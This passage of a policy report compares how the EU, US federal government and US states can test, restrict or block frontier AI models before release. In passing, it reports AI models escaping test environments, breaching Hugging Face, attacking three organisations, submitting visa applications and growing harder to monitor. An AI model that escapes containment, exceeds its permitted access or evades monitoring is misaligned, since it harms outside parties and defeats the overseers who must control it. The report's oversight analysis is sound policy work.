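Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Article 91 lets it require documents and information from providers. It must explain why it wants them and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European AI Board. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has received isn't enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission first adopts a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. The provider must then give that access without technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

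The access can go well beyond that of an ordinary customer. It may include:

- application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to the model;
- the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and its source code;
- the computers that host it;
- the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is responding;
- any internal access that the provider's own employees have.

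An evaluator who uses only a public interface sees how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. Access to the weights would let an evaluator study what the model can do with those safeguards removed, which matters if someone might steal the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluation, which would keep the provider from learning the test questions and training the model to pass them.

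The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them under EU procurement rules or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, since many of the people able to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

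Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't require such an evaluation and must only be "necessary and appropriate". Before using any of these measures, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

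Article 101 allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse information or access, or ignore a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The 3 percent limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

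Fining a provider takes time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can also see the Commission's file, although only the provider's outside lawyers and experts can see some confidential documents. The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

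### Does this amount to approval?

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. This is a defensible description of what might happen to a particular model, but it would be misleading as a description of what normally happens. No rule requires the AI Office to evaluate a model before release, and a release isn't delayed if the Office doesn't respond. The Commission can therefore block releases, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

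The closest thing to a veto is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. Before it even opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Three conditions apply:

- The matter is urgent.
- There is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
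- The Commission has found, on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

The last condition is the main difference between this power and approval. A drug regulator can refuse a medicine because the evidence of its safety is too weak, even if the manufacturer has broken no rule, but the Commission has to identify a likely infringement. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission could treat weak safeguards as a breach in themselves.

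It is less certain that the power covers an unreleased model. A developer could argue that, because the Act excludes research and testing, it can't yet have broken any duty to evaluate the model. But the duty to notify can begin during training, Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and an order "preventing" availability would make little sense if the Commission could issue it only after release. The Commission probably has its best case when a developer has announced a release date but has failed to notify the Commission about the model or assess it properly.

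A developer could also challenge the blocking power itself. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A power to block products is a large addition to procedural rules, and the preamble doesn't explain it. The regulation also doesn't set a maximum duration for interim measures or describe a hearing before they take effect, although general EU rights to be heard would probably still apply.

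### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has begun by asking providers questions. Its help site describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and notes that the AI Office had been holding them since the previous year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. By 1 September the requests had gone to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

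In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also reported that summer that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in "extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first such threat the Commission had made publicly in connection with specific incidents.

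In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the breaches. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or demanded access to their models. When it announced in July that enforcement was starting, it did not name any model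 it had designated as posing systemic risk.

The incidents also raise the question of how far the Act reaches before release, because both happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October lawyers questioned whether the Act applies to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would extend the duty to control systemic risk to a developer's own laboratory. If the Act does not apply, its strictest rules for models have a serious gap, since a model can attack outsiders before it is on the market.

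Even with a favourable reading of the law, the AI Office would need staff who can run its own evaluations. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies report about their computing use and test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

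## What does the US government test before release, and can it stop a model?

The US government tests frontier models before release only when developers agree, and no federal law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to wait for the results. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, one of them only days after its public release.

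### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the main testing programme. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and grew out of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

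Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. These give better evidence of capability, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The tests focus on national security, so they leave out most of the concerns behind the EU's high-risk class, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates.

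CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, including some of unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't separate tests before release from later ones, name the models, or mention whether a result ever delayed a launch. Axios notes that CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is a Chinese developer outside the five agreements, so the evaluation is little evidence of how CAISI's work with American labs affects their releases. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", so each company decides what to fix.

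### How Claude Mythos led to an executive order

Testing became a White House concern because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave the model to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

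Ball and Frazier see the underlying problem as timing. A lab can know what its model can do weeks or months before the hospitals and local governments that would have to defend themselves. Giving defenders a head start doesn't require finding the model unsafe, and the order that followed was designed mainly to provide one.

The White House nearly signed an earlier version of the order in late May but abruptly postponed it after inviting leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), which describes the two texts as nearly identical. The main change was a shorter review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30. It also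 adds the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the agencies must consult.

### The order of 2 June, step by step

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process:

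1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
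4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a month of vetting before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March 2027 could release the model to partners on 31 March and to everyone else weeks or months later.

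The order doesn't set a pass mark either. The benchmark determines which models get the government's attention, but the order doesn't specify what should happen if testers find something alarming. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the definition, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

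Developers face no penalty for staying out. But in a law firm's guide, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn that developers who stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners themselves. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

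Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't promise that the government won't block a release. The disclaimer covers only the powers in that section, and Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for acting against the intent of the disclaimer.

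### From August to the September accord

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't readily check which models it covers or whether any developer has given the government the full 30 days. The clearest public example of the process came in June, when one developer, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the developer calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

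On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord on how the companies govern themselves. Duball gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

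The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already taking or had already promised some of these steps.

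The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
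| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Stan points out that no date applies to the auditors' actual work. Even a prompt audit might not count as pre-release review, because the auditor assesses a company's controls, and the company can release a model while the audit is under way. The accord could still matter if auditors find weak controls and boards act on the findings. The day before the signing, OpenAI decided on its own to hold back a model over safety concerns.

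The administration negotiated the dates through a task force it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The task force has told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. It did so after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order to companies as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

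The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. It has asked the President's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the task force acts on that report, federal review could expand beyond cybersecurity, the focus of the June order.

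### Can the president require testing?

Ball and Frazier argued in May that the president probably can't make labs submit their models for vetting. Two of the three laws they considered, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (which underlies many US sanctions) and the Communications Act of 1934, would need readings so stretched that courts would probably reject them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more serious candidate, because President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order to require testing of AI models, though Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Title I of the Act lets the president direct companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III provides loan guarantees and grants for making critical goods. Title VII, the closest fit, lets the government gather information from companies, for instance by inspecting their books and records. But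 Ball and Frazier argue that Congress intended that power for tasks such as finding weak points in supply chains, and that requiring a company to hand over a model for testing is a different kind of demand.

The argument on Title VII is less certain than the rest. A model's ability to attack defence networks is somewhat relevant to national readiness, and Biden's order shows that a president may be willing to rely on the Act and leave it to companies to object. Ball and Frazier call their review preliminary because the administration hadn't explained its view of the law.

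They proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks instead. If CAISI found that a model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, it would tell CISA. If CISA's director then judged that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently, the director could draw on an existing federal fund to help likely victims prepare. They expected labs to cooperate because no company would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. The June order took a similar approach, with a longer window.

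Ball and Frazier asked whether the government could compel a test but didn't discuss export controls. Five weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models without requiring a test.

### Export controls as a power to block

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs, according to an analysis in Lawfare. This was the first one applied to an AI model, although HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the bureau had sent such letters before, including to Nvidia over exports to China.

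In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials would decide each application separately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying (凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's copy of the letter). US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could hardly check every user's citizenship in that time, so it shut off access for everyone.

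The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Anthropic complained that the directive didn't specify the security concern (ABC News (2026), *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The company said the concern was about reported "jailbreaks", methods of getting round a model's safeguards (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). These explanations may be compatible, but none includes a published safety standard that the models had failed.

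Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. For 18 days, Anthropic's two models were in effect under an approval regime, with the review coming after release.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the preclearance regime that the June order disclaimed. That fairly describes the directive's effect, but the directive is legally consistent with the order because the order's disclaimer doesn't apply to export-control law.

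Whether export-control law really reaches this far is a harder question. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses of exported technology. Lawfare considers the general framework at least plausible on its face. There are three main objections:

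- The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable, and the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog sees this exemption as a plausible way out for Anthropic.
- Traditional export controls assume that an item moves from one country to another, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* observes. A foreign customer of a hosted model receives its answers, while the model itself stays on the company's servers.
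- The controls covered one company. The Cato Institute argues that if such restrictions are lawful and necessary, they should apply to other labs' models with advanced cyber abilities too.

Commerce withdrew the controls so quickly that courts had little chance to settle any of this.

The objection about widely available software would be much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company had used. The government may therefore have a stronger legal case if it sends the letter before release, and the voluntary testing programmes help it learn about a model early enough to do so. It still couldn't use export controls to forbid a purely domestic release. A developer could in principle go on serving Americans if it verified its users' citizenship and kept its own foreign staff away from the model, though few consumer services could do that at short notice.

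The US government can therefore block a model faster than the European Commission can, and under fewer published conditions. The Commission must first find a likely breach, whereas Lutnick didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any safety rule in his letter.

### When the reviewer is also a customer and regulator

The US government also buys the kind of models it asks to test. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that designation to an American company, and Anthropic went to a federal appeals court. R Street Institute points out that the export controls came while that case was pending.

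Outsiders can't tell from the sequence of events whether the contract dispute caused the shutdown, and the government published neither its criteria nor its evidence. The official explanation was security flaws, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks even though the wider dispute continued. A reviewer with no contracts at stake wouldn't raise the same suspicion.

The roles also overlap within individual agencies. Commerce includes both CAISI, to which developers voluntarily give unreleased models, and the bureau that can require a licence for them. The NSA decides which models are covered, and as an intelligence agency it has an obvious interest in tools that find vulnerabilities. The June order calls for confidentiality and limits on how the government uses a model during the access period, but it leaves the agencies to work out those limits with developers.

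This affects what a developer can safely share. Testers get their best evidence from a model with its safeguards removed, but that model could also give the department its best grounds for an export restriction. Refusing also has drawbacks, such as lost contracts and a late start on a licence dispute, so HSF Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary the review is. Developers have mostly kept cooperating, and Anthropic is among the accord's signatories. They may trust the process, or they may think staying outside would be worse.

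In its response to the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

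## What do US state laws require, and what would Congress add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models. All three make the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. None requires a developer to get approval or wait for a government test before releasing a model. Several federal proposals would go further by requiring federal testing or letting the government stop a model, but Congress hasn't enacted any of them. Most would also pre-empt, or displace, state laws.

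### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is less strict and relies on disclosure. According to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, it writes into law safety commitments that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

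SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document explains how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, chooses whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights from theft. The law doesn't set the danger thresholds, so a company can choose lenient ones, but it violates state law if it doesn't follow the framework it published.

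Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a model's help with weapons or its escape from the developer's control. Because a developer can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, the state may have no time to react before release.

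SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is far below the EU's maximum, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

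### New York and Illinois

New York also dropped a proposed ban. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have prohibited releasing any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December in return for amendments that replaced the ban with duties close to California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

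Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

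The Illinois audit, like the audits in the September accord, isn't a pre-release review, because a company can release several models between yearly visits. But it addresses a weakness in the California law, under which outsiders have little way to know whether a company follows its published plan.

The sponsors of the three laws don't seem to think disclosure is enough. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the sponsors called on leading companies to agree on an independently verified pace of development until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

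### Warner's bills: mandatory access, no veto

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, in July to make federal testing compulsory (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). The bill defines a frontier model by capability, covering any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). Developers would have to judge for themselves whether a new model qualifies unless the government gave them a test.

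PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. Developers that fail to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available. The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST.

S.5061 would replace the voluntary June order's window of up to 30 days with a shorter, compulsory one, but the NSA couldn't block a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the developer would need no approval and wouldn't have to fix what the testers found. It could release the model on the 22nd day even if the NSA had found that the model could shut down a power grid, though the government would have had three weeks to warn the grid's operators.

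Warner's later version lengthens the access period to 45 days and provides for an AI Safety Board. It failed in the Senate after a Republican objected, and Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### OpenAI's blueprint and the problem of capacity

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

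The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a markup of the plan two weeks later. The markup, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), argues that this evaluation binds a developer only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI has no veto, so a bad result doesn't stop the release. The developer only has to wait for the result, publish it and explain its response. If the deadline passes before there is a result, the developer has nothing to publish or explain, and the evaluation has only delayed the release.

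If CAISI could finish 15 evaluations a year and developers submitted 25 models, ten would be released without a completed evaluation, even if every developer obeyed the law. A surge of releases would leave more models unevaluated, just when the government most needed to know what new models could do. The 1938 US drug law also set a deadline for the regulator, but the FDA could refuse a drug before the deadline passed.

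Money alone may not solve this. The main House draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI about $100 million a year ($300 million in total, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). Khan thinks computing power for tests is relatively cheap. It is harder to get experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and computers cleared for classified work. She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

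The case for OpenAI's design is reasonable. A deadline stops a slow or hostile agency from holding a model indefinitely, and without a veto no single official decides what the public may use. Publishing a damning evaluation could also deter customers, and the plan would keep developers liable for severe harm. Khan accepts that this combination could work for most risks. The combination is weakest for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

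### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

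In July the two introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier models but sorts the companies behind them into tiers:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
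| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a framework, undergo an annual audit and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Unlike the EU's tiers, these depend on how much a company earns and spends. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would reach some laboratories that train expensive models before they sell much. But a laboratory with almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

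The registration rule would bar a large developer from developing or releasing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. It resembles licensing in that respect, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the bill doesn't make the developer wait for an official to accept it.

Private companies, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would do most of the examining. A very large developer would have to hire one and give it unredacted records. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if a new capability overturned its earlier conclusion. A developer wouldn't have to wait for a report before releasing a model.

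The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and requires Commerce to revoke the licence of any verifier that misses serious failings. But it also shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. Khan questions building a private assessment market for roughly five frontier laboratories, since government staff could probably start sooner and would have no client to please.

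### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, in five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
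3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding, for 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Except on constitutional grounds, no court could pause the provisional order before Commerce issued a final one. If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March 2027, it could keep a model off the market for 45 days, until 15 April, without a judge examining the evidence. By comparison, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days.

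The legal test may also be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, Commerce would have to show that a serious risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the June export controls had been imposed for that reason, the bill would have made them unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign military use. But the limit would still apply if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason, so a court might examine the government's actual reasons.

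Trahan proposed revisions in November, so the text could change before a committee votes on it. Groups that had criticised the June draft viewed the July version more favourably. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its narrower pre-emption and strong auditing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

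### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. As Stan reports, citing Reuters, the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could go to federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

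Senators had hoped to introduce the bill in September, but by the end of that month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Anthropic has proposed two different federal powers. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under its draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence and that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

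The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in when a court gets involved. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce stop a model before a court reviews the decision, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge to stop it. The June shutdown, which Commerce imposed by letter, is a good argument for involving a judge early. But if a developer publishes a model's weights while the case is pending, no court order can get them back.

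| Proposal | Who examines the model | Power to stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's S.5061 | NSA, for at least 21 days before release | None | Introduced in July 2026; later 45-day version blocked in the Senate |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, before release and up to a deadline | None | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, continuously | Commerce, by emergency order | Introduced in July; revisions in November |
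| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | In dispute | The government, subject to court challenge | Stalled in late September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators without licences | A court, at the government's request | Company draft, under revision |

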